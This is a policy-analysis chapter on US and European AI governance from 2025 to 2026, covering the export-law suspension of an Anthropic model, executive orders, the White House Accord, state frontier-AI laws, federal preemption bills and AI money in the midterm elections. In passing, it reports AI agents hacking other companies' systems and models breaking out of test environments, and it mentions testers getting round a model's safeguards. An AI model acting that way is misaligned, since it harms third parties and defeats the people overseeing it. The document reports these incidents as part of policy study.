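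BIS's 2022 letter to Nvidia shows that even a letter can be precise, since it contained a threshold and named the countries. Officials had by then spent years considering which chips mattered, and the lack of similar work on models may be why the June letter named only two products. But chips are also easier to regulate, because their speed can be measured and they have to be shipped. The AI Diffusion Rule had included a control prepared in advance, but it covered model weights and would not have stopped a foreigner from using Fable.

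The June order therefore counts against the claim that shocks lead to little change when nobody has a draft, because officials without a suitable draft adopted a more drastic measure than many advocates had proposed. Preparation seems to have affected how precisely they could act more than whether they acted. A prepared procedure might still have let them suspend Fable, but it would have required them to state what was wrong and how to fix it.

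### What a prepared procedure would have specified

The threshold is the hardest part to write. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) contrasts an incremental-risk test, which measures how much a model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools, with a capability test, which checks only whether the model has a dangerous ability. In the terms of the first view, the incremental test counts only the share of the attacker's gain that other suppliers could not replace, (1 − *s*), while the capability test ignores *s*.

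The two sides disagreed about *s* as well as about the test. If other public models could do everything the testers got Fable to do, *s* was close to 1 and the order prevented almost nothing. If the testers had found a way to reach abilities that only Mythos had, *s* was much lower. The incremental test keeps restrictions rare but requires officials to know what every rival model can do. The capability test is easier to apply and allows earlier action, which matters because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. But it could cover almost every frontier model.

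After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a scoring system for ways round a model's safeguards with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would measure:

- how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Officials could adopt such a scale and attach consequences to particular scores. Hoefer finds that CAISI's existing tests lack such consequences. Officials would need to choose the scores that trigger them themselves, because the companies drafting the scale would be subject to it.

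A rule on evidence would specify who has to confirm a report before the government acts on it. CAISI could repeat the testers' work and run the same tests on competing models. The House members asked for this comparison, which would have addressed the main factual dispute. Commerce would also have to share its findings with the developer, using a secure channel for any secret parts.

Giving a company notice before suspending its model involves a trade-off, because a dangerous model can do harm while the order is disputed. One solution is to let officials suspend a model immediately in an emergency, as long as they explain why within a few days and hear the company's response. In less urgent cases, the company would get time to repair the safeguards first. Anthropic took about two weeks to repair its safeguards in June, much longer than the 90 minutes it says it had.

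The scope of the restriction should match the danger. If only one version of a model has weak safeguards, the government could restrict that version and let trusted defenders keep using the other. It should also exempt the developer's foreign staff, since Rozenshtein warned that excluding them could remove the researchers needed to fix the problem. But if the danger is that criminals will misuse the model, the restriction has to cover Americans too. Export law was not written for that, so Congress would have to create the power.

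The procedure would also need an appeal to someone other than the official who issued the order. In June Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with Lutnick, who had signed the order against it. The 2018 Act exempts Commerce's export decisions from the ordinary law on court review of federal agencies, so a challenger has to show something more serious, such as that the department exceeded its powers. Congress could instead let a judge examine the evidence within days, in secret if necessary, while the suspension remained in force.

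## Does competition with China hold back rules at home?

When the Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, the United States had no law designed for withdrawing a dangerous model at home. The administration had resisted such laws since taking office, often citing China as the reason. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (quoted in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026).

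### Two arguments from the same rivalry

Opponents of domestic rules argue that a country in a race shouldn't slow its own developers, because its rival won't slow down too. Supporters of oversight reply that rivalry makes AI a security matter. They argue that if a model can break into banks' computers, the government needs to know before foreign spies or criminals get hold of it.

Both sides are arguing about the same sum. A rule is worth having when

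*H* > *K* + *G*

where *H* is the harm the rule prevents, *K* is its cost to the country's own developers and users, and *G* is the cost of the ground lost to the rival because of the rule. Suppose *H* is $10 billion, *K* is $6 billion and *G* is $5 billion. The rule then costs $1 billion more than it saves. If the rival's developers carry a similar burden, *G* falls to about zero and the rule is worth having.

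The two sides expect different behaviour from a government that sees its lead shrinking. If the race argument is right about how officials think, officials will weaken domestic rules because any delay is more likely to lose them the lead. If the security argument is right, they will add oversight of cyberattacks, weapons and stolen models but have no new reason to regulate matters such as bias in hiring.

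By one measure, the American lead shrank. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that in late 2024, Chinese models with downloadable weights handled less than 2 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In 2026, they had about 61 percent of the usage among its top models. Usage depends on price as well as quality, so this doesn't show that the Chinese models are as capable as American ones.

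### Four American measures in twelve months

| Date | Measure | Who has duties | Main duties | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Federal agencies | Sue states, withhold some funds, draft a national standard | A growing number of state AI laws |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on review before release | Federal agencies; developers may take part | Set up early government access to the most capable models | Anthropic's Mythos, which was unusually good at finding software flaws |
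| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies, by promise | Internal controls, monitoring, outside audits, board oversight | AI agents that hacked other companies |
| 3 December 2026 | Deadlines for the Accord | The same six | Safety teams and auditors by 31 December; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | An Accord with no dates |

The December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), openly relies on the race argument. In it, President Trump wrote that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" if the country was to win. His other complaints had little to do with China. He argued that fifty sets of state rules would burden start-ups, and that some states were forcing ideological bias into models or regulating beyond their borders.

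A president can't repeal a state law, so Trump gave instructions to federal agencies. The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to list "onerous" ones, and states with listed laws would lose part of their federal broadband money. Trump also asked two advisers to draft a federal law that would displace conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. Those exceptions did not apply to the lawsuits. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the Justice Department later joined a suit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

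Colorado's law has little to do with national security, so even a supporter of the security argument might have been willing to give it up. But Trump also told the commerce secretary to look for state laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. That instruction could cover safety-reporting laws such as California's SB 53, so officials were not exempting the rules that supporters of the security argument would want to keep.

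### The review that shrank from 90 days to 30

Less than six months later, Trump approved a form of government review. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about it (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). Officials prepared an order, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May.

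The president called off the signing of an AI executive order a few hours beforehand. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Competition with China may not have been the only reason. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites sources who said several chief executives could not attend.

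Trump signed the order without a ceremony on 2 June. The draft had given the government up to 90 days' access to a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners, and the final order reduced this to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The only other notable change added the commerce secretary to the officials consulted. Concern about competition, whether Trump's or the industry's, therefore shortened the maximum review by two-thirds but did not eliminate it.

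*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the final text of the order, as published in the Federal Register. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify for the framework, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can ask whether their model qualifies, give the government early access and help choose the trusted partners. Trump's stated reason for the order was that advanced AI creates "new national security considerations". Most of the order concerns network defence, and it directs agencies to protect their own systems and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws. It also rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence.

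A short government review before a model's release would probably set a country back less than opponents fear. If American models were six months ahead, a 90-day delay would cut the lead at release by half, and a 30-day delay would cut it by a sixth. But the developer can train its next model while officials examine the current one, and the government can meanwhile use the current one to find flaws in its own networks. The company loses sales during the delay, but not necessarily research time. Competition with China is a stronger argument against limits on training, which would slow research directly.

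Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but told O'Brien that the National Security Agency had too much discretion. He said officials could "weaponize" the process against companies they were fighting, and named Anthropic. The administration kept the resulting framework private, which made such abuse harder to rule out. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller developers objected. On 9 September a coalition was still asking Trump to release the framework, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026).

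### The Accord and its deadlines

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, among others. Trump responded by inviting technology executives to the White House on 29 September, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to the one-page Accord. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general.

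In the Accord, the companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking. They also agreed to outside audits and a board committee to review progress. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no means of enforcement. Trump called the Accord "a form of protection" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

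Amodei called it only "a start", and the text leaves room for future "laws or regulations", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it a start, Duball reports. Trump's adviser David Sacks sounded more satisfied, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The Accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. By the end of that month, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a board committee meeting by then. SpaceX now appears on the list in place of xAI, which it owns. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor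 model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet looked at a model.

### Developers change their position

Leading developers had long used the race argument themselves. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum that they could not slow down because China would not.

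On 10 June 2026, eight days after Trump's second order, Amodei published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), that went much further than the order. He argued that politics was moving far too slowly for a technology that had come to write most of the code at major AI companies within four years. He called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, a government power to "block or deter deployment" of models that failed, and safeguards against political favouritism. Two days later, Commerce sent Anthropic its letter under a law that contained none of the process he had described.

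Strict tests could help a company that can already afford them. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The proposal could still be right, but self-interest is a reason for someone other than the largest developers to write the tests.

Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman published their own plans within a few weeks of Amodei's. All three wanted independent evaluators to test frontier models before release and a single body to set standards, as The Next Web reported in *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. They differed on what should happen when a model fails. In OpenAI's plan the evaluator can't block a release, but in Anthropic's the government can block or reverse one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

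In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no company or country can slow down alone. Opponents of regulation share that premise but conclude that the United States should not restrain itself, while the signatories want governments to reduce *G* by agreeing on restraint. Amodei still spoke in terms of a race after the September meeting, when he said the country had to "win safely".

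### Why the measures stayed voluntary

The administration feared losing ground to China, so it publicly rejected anything like "an FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But officials privately admitted that leaving AI entirely alone was untenable, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

The law also limited what Trump could do. No statute let him require companies to submit models for testing, and Congress was at an impasse. But Duball reports that he opposed federal legislation, so he was not seeking this power. The federal law he had requested in December 2025 was meant mainly to displace state rules.

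Industry pressure is harder to assess because the heads of three leading developers have asked for outside testing. But they had not agreed on a power to block releases, and Trump had close ties with several of the companies. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The gift may have helped OpenAI gain access, but there is no evidence that it led to the Accord being voluntary. Trump also justified the voluntary approach by saying that models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. If he is right, the auditors in his own Accord will have the same difficulty.

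Competition with China seems to have made the administration reluctant to write permanent rules in advance, but not reluctant to intervene when a model frightened officials. In June officials forced Anthropic's models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, although both companies were among the country's best hopes of staying ahead. This may be worse for developers than permanent rules, since they can plan for a published test but not for a sudden intervention.

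Federal oversight grew over the year, though the race argument implies that it should not have if the US lead over China was shrinking. The security argument fits the June order better, since the order dealt with hacking and little else. Neither argument explains the timing of the federal steps, and the theory of shocks is more useful there because Mythos came just before one step and the rogue agents before another.

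### Europe: later duties for most companies

The European Union, which has few frontier developers, is a useful example of a government that is already behind. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat Europe as a warning about heavy regulation, though they also blame its limited venture capital. The AI Act can't have caused most of the gap, because its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, when American and Chinese companies were already well ahead. Older European rules, such as those on personal data, may have contributed.

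Fear of falling further behind led the EU to change its AI Act. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness criticised the burden of the EU's technology rules, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify and postpone some of them. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to delay the Act's duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They also agreed to delay the duties for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had separately withdrawn a proposed directive on liability for AI.

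Competitiveness was one reason for the delay. Another was that the standards bodies had not finished writing the detailed technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to show that they complied.

The postponement also did not cover the developers most involved in a race with China. The EU's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026. *K*, the cost to Europe's own companies, seems to explain this choice better than concern about the race does. *K* is fairly low for the general-purpose rules because most frontier developers are American. The delayed duties on high-risk uses would have cost European businesses most, because they apply to thousands of employers, banks and manufacturers there.

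### How much China's own rules prove

The race argument depends on Chinese developers working under few restrictions. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that China already reviews public AI services before release and has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. In their view, the United States no longer has to wait for China to reciprocate before acting cautiously. They add that Beijing discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which a country that put winning the race above everything else would not do. That inference is weaker, because Beijing may be accepting slower progress now to secure its own supply of chips for a longer race.

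Critics often object that China's rules mainly serve political control, and this is largely true of its tests, which concentrate on what a model will say. But a developer has to do the same work and wait for the same approval whether the aim is safety or censorship. Chinese companies might have advanced faster without this review, but their quick progress under it is good evidence that review before release need not cripple an industry.

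The objection is stronger against the claim that China has already matched the safety rules Amodei wants. A model that can hack can still pass China's tests, whereas a rule against that ability could force a developer to keep its best model off the market for months. China's filing system offers little evidence about how much harm such a delay would do, or whether Beijing would accept it. The system also covers only services offered to the public, so a company can use a more powerful model internally without passing the review.

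Beijing has felt competitive pressure too. In 2023, it softened its draft rules on generative AI within four months, though it kept the review. If a Chinese laboratory built a model as good at hacking as Mythos, Beijing's response would be more informative. An order to delay the model would greatly weaken the American claim that restraint is one-sided, while a quick public release would strengthen it.

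## Does public concern become law? US states and Congress compared

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 American voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Yet Congress has passed no law on frontier models, while California and New York each have one.

Surveys in 2026 found similar attitudes. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports a February survey in which 63 percent of adults gave that answer, 19 percent thought the pace about right and 2 percent thought it too slow. YouGov also put the share at 63 percent, with 68 percent among Democrats, 65 percent among independents and 56 percent among Republicans, a small gap between the parties by American standards. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March that 45 percent of Democrats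 and 38 percent of Republicans had a negative view of AI, while far fewer in either party had a positive one.

People agree much less about who should act. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the industry itself, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president.

### Why broad concern can be weak

Few people seem to vote on AI. Before the congressional elections of November 2026, the economy came first in a Pew survey (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The economy, healthcare and the war in Iran led Gallup's list of issues (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). An AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (reported in EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

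A legislator who ignores an issue risks losing only the people who would change their vote over it. Their number is

*V* × *c* × *i*

where *V* is the number of voters, *c* is the share who are concerned, and *i* is the share of those who would switch candidates because of it. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House race and 63 percent of them think AI is moving too fast. If one in a hundred of those would switch, 1,890 votes are at risk, which would matter only in a very close race. If one in ten would switch, the number is 18,900, enough to decide many contests. Polls on AI usually measure *c*, but a legislator needs to know *i*.

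We can reasonably expect *i* to be low. A voter has one vote for a candidate with positions on dozens of subjects, and someone worried about both rent and AI will probably vote based on rent. The parties' supporters are also similar, which makes it hard to tell which candidate to punish. Developers, by contrast, are the kind of small group that Olson expected to organise.

Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated public support in each US state for 39 policies on subjects such as abortion, healthcare and education. States were more likely to adopt a policy if more of their residents supported it, but policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. It matched more often on prominent issues and in states with professional legislatures, whose members have good pay, long sessions and large staffs. The study did not cover AI, but its results suggest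 that majorities worried about AI will get laws in some states and not in others.

### California's second attempt

California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, passed both houses of the legislature by large majorities in 2024. The bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. After legislators amended it, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

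Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored where a model would be used. A two-thirds vote in each house could have overridden the veto, but the state's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess the risks, that the state collect reports of incidents and that the law protect whistleblowers. It endorsed no bill, but Wiener rewrote his next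 one, SB 53, to follow much of its advice. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
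| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer decides, but must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
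| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, 30 percent for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

For a model whose computation cost $200 million, the most serious violations of SB 1047 could have brought penalties of $20 million the first time and $60 million the next. SB 53 leaves the decision to release a model with the company. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, which the experts' advice supported, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

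Public opinion can't easily explain why one bill failed and the other passed. Pew found that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in both 2024 and 2025, and there is no obvious sign of a large shift in California either. But the bill changed, and Newsom accepted it once its main duty was disclosure. Anthropic also endorsed it, so the industry view explains the contents of SB 53 fairly well.

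The evidence from SB 53 for the third view is mixed. No AI disaster preceded the law, which counts against the claim that major measures need a shock. But preparation clearly affected its text. The experts gave the governor proposals he had asked for, which made it easier for him to sign a frontier AI law after vetoing an earlier one.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, weakened a frontier AI bill without vetoing it. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December, Hochul agreed to sign it if the legislature replaced much of the text with language based on SB 53. She agreed even though, about a week earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies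 to challenge state AI laws.

The final version is still somewhat stricter than California's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal proposals, developers in New York must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. Large developers must also keep the state informed about who owns them.

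Illinois's SB 315 has the same 72-hour limit and the same maximum penalty, and it would also require independent audits. The legislature passed it in May 2026, and it was awaiting the governor's signature in early June. Parts of SB 1047 have returned in other states, but its ban on releasing dangerous models has not. Early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have licensed private auditors of AI, but the final law only orders a study.

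California, New York and Illinois all have professional legislatures, as Lax and Phillips would predict. But Democrats also control the government in all three, and California is home to several leading developers. Three states are too few to show which of these factors mattered. Single-party control probably helped, because a governor who dislikes a bill from the same party's legislators has a reason to bargain over it, as Hochul did. Even so, both governors removed the strictest duties, and neither had much reason to fear that voters would notice.

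### Overriding state laws as the price of a federal one

Members of Congress disagree about federal duties for developers, but they have fought hardest over preemption, which is whether federal law should override state AI laws. Developers want one national set of rules instead of many state ones. Many supporters of AI safety would accept federal duties only if states could set stricter ones. Each side has had enough votes to block the other.

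| Proposal | New federal duties or powers | Effect on state laws | Nearest veto point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Ten-year ban on enforcing AI laws | The Senate, which removed it |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety frameworks; audits every six months | Overrides laws on model development for three years | House Republican leaders |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yearly audits; power to halt deployment | Overrides laws on catastrophic risk, with no end date | House Republican leaders |
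| Senate talks, September 2026 | Duty of care; power to block a release | Overrides state AI laws | Chairman of the Commerce Committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | Outside evaluation; power to block a model | Keeps stronger state laws | House Republican leaders |
| SAFE AI Act draft, late 2026 | Government tests and standards; power to block a release | Keeps stronger state laws | House Republican leaders |
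| MONITOR Act, late 2026 | Licence required before release | Keeps stronger state laws | Chairman of the Commerce Committee |

House leaders appear so often in the table because they decide which bills reach a vote. A bill that gets past them still faces the Senate's 60-vote rule for ending debate and a possible veto.

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main budget bill by a single vote. The bill contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. At least one member who voted for the bill later said she had not noticed the moratorium. The Senate's 60-vote rule does not apply to budget bills, so a minority of senators could not have blocked it. But governors and attorneys general from both parties objected to losing their powers. Senators tried a five-year version, which failed when one of its negotiators withdrew. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

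The Senate was less united against the moratorium than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, its main supporter there, voted to remove it once it was clear that it would fail. The wider public probably had little to do with the result either. State officials had their own powers to defend and could reach their senators directly, so they served the moratorium's opponents as lobbyists usually serve companies. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again circulating language in November to stop states enforcing AI laws. Congress did not adopt it, and Trump issued his executive order the next month.

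On 4 June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have put duties much like those of SB 53 into federal law. The Future of Privacy Forum found that it also went further than the states by licensing the auditors of large developers. The sponsors wanted to raise the budget of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to an explanatory document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). In exchange, states could not have regulated the development of models for three years. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the main duties on developers would also have expired after three years.

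The draft left states free to regulate how people use AI, but it is sometimes unclear whether a law regulates use or development. A state law on chatbots, for example, might require a company to change how it trains the model. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft turned a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state laws. Texas Republican Chip Roy also objected, calling preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

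Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced part of it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill limited preemption to catastrophic risks and left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. This won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Trahan's office. Obernolte's office continued to argue that the country needed a uniform standard to prevent a "patchwork" of state regulations.

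Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was still not satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, he pointed out that the bill would override state laws at once, while the private auditors it relied on would take years to establish, so nobody would be checking developers in the meantime. He also objected that preemption now had no end date, and that developers would decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a high-risk model outweighed the dangers, although the government could halt its deployment. The gap in oversight is a serious flaw, but Congress could fix it fairly easily by delaying preemption until the auditors are ready. It would be harder to settle who should decide whether a model is released.

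Senators were meanwhile negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state laws. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Cruz had cancelled one committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, and the negotiators had not published the bill's text by 14 September.

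In November the House sponsors stopped trying to override the states. On the 19th, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, and Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Republican from Utah, welcomed that it would let her state write its own safeguards.

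A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act followed within about two weeks, along with the MONITOR Act from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a newsletter article sympathetic to such laws, compare both with the revised FRONTIER Act:

- Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them even internally. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of its research. Developers would be liable for unintended harm that their models cause to others.
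- The MONITOR Act would require government approval for each release, based on tests by independent organisations.
- The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations and sets no binding safety standards.

All three would let the government block a dangerous model, a power officials lacked when they used export law against Anthropic in June. But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait. The commerce secretary could still issue emergency orders almost immediately.

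Obernolte is not a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, apparently because it dropped preemption, although Trahan says they are still talking. He may have other objections, but he had presented a uniform national standard as one of the bill's main purposes. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act shows that some Republicans care more about their own states' powers than about uniformity, but one Republican is far short of the number needed to end debate in the Senate.

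When Congress does nothing, the state laws stay in force, so their supporters are in a strong position to refuse any federal bill that offers less than California and New York already do. Developers also have a reason to accept stricter federal duties if more states pass their own laws. States could therefore bring about a federal law by making it expensive for companies to operate without one, even if most voters never make AI a priority.

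### AI money and the elections of November 2026

Both sides of the dispute paid for election campaigns, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a count of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

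The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a candidate who shared its views.

Both networks were more cautious after that. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Among such races, Leading the Future spent the most, $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

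Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centres helped them win. That may be true in some races, but most Republicans in close races lost whichever AI network supported them, including candidates backed by the pro-regulation side. A general swing against the president's party explains these losses at least as well as anger over data centres does. Surveys of voters' priorities also suggest that AI was not the main cause.

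Super PACs can influence Congress without winning elections if legislators fear becoming their next target. White (2026) says in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that cryptocurrency companies have relied on this fear. Their main network backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White thinks such results have weakened its influence over Congress. The same may be true of Leading the Future, which had just over $20 million left.

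Recent AI incidents explain the contents of the SAFE AI Act better than the election does, although three strict bills within about a month of the election would fit that explanation. Jacobs, one of the act's sponsors, cited models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Beyer, another sponsor, cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. The sponsors had probably been working on the outline for longer than the 16 days between the election and its release. The election may still have made them more confident about publishing it.

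The election has made it much easier to hold a vote on a frontier bill, but only slightly easier to enact one. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills come to a vote, which removes the nearest veto points in the table. Thune and Cruz will no longer control the Senate's agenda. But Republicans will still have enough senators to block most bills, and Trump, who opposed federal AI legislation as recently as September, can veto anything that passes. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

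### Votes on data centres

Opponents of AI had far more success against data centres in their own towns. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the congressional elections. A separate poll cited by EconoTimes found that 72 percent of people opposed an AI data centre in their community, only 9 points more than the share who think AI is advancing too quickly. The number of worried people therefore can't explain the difference in results.

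Part of the explanation is that the local effects of a data centre are easy to see. Residents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. Someone who expects a data centre to add $15 a month, or $180 a year, to the household bill would know whom to blame. The danger that a model will help somebody build a weapon may be far more serious, but it is spread across the whole country and nobody can say when it will happen. In Olson's terms, the neighbours of a data centre are a small group with a lot at stake.

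Ballot measures also help public concern become law. Besley and Coate (2008) argue in *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* that elected officials can ignore the majority on a minor issue because voters choose candidates for other reasons, and that a separate vote on the issue prevents this. Someone who ranks living costs first and data centres tenth can vote against a data centre without giving up their preferred candidate on living costs. In the earlier formula, *i* no longer matters, and a majority is enough to decide the issue.

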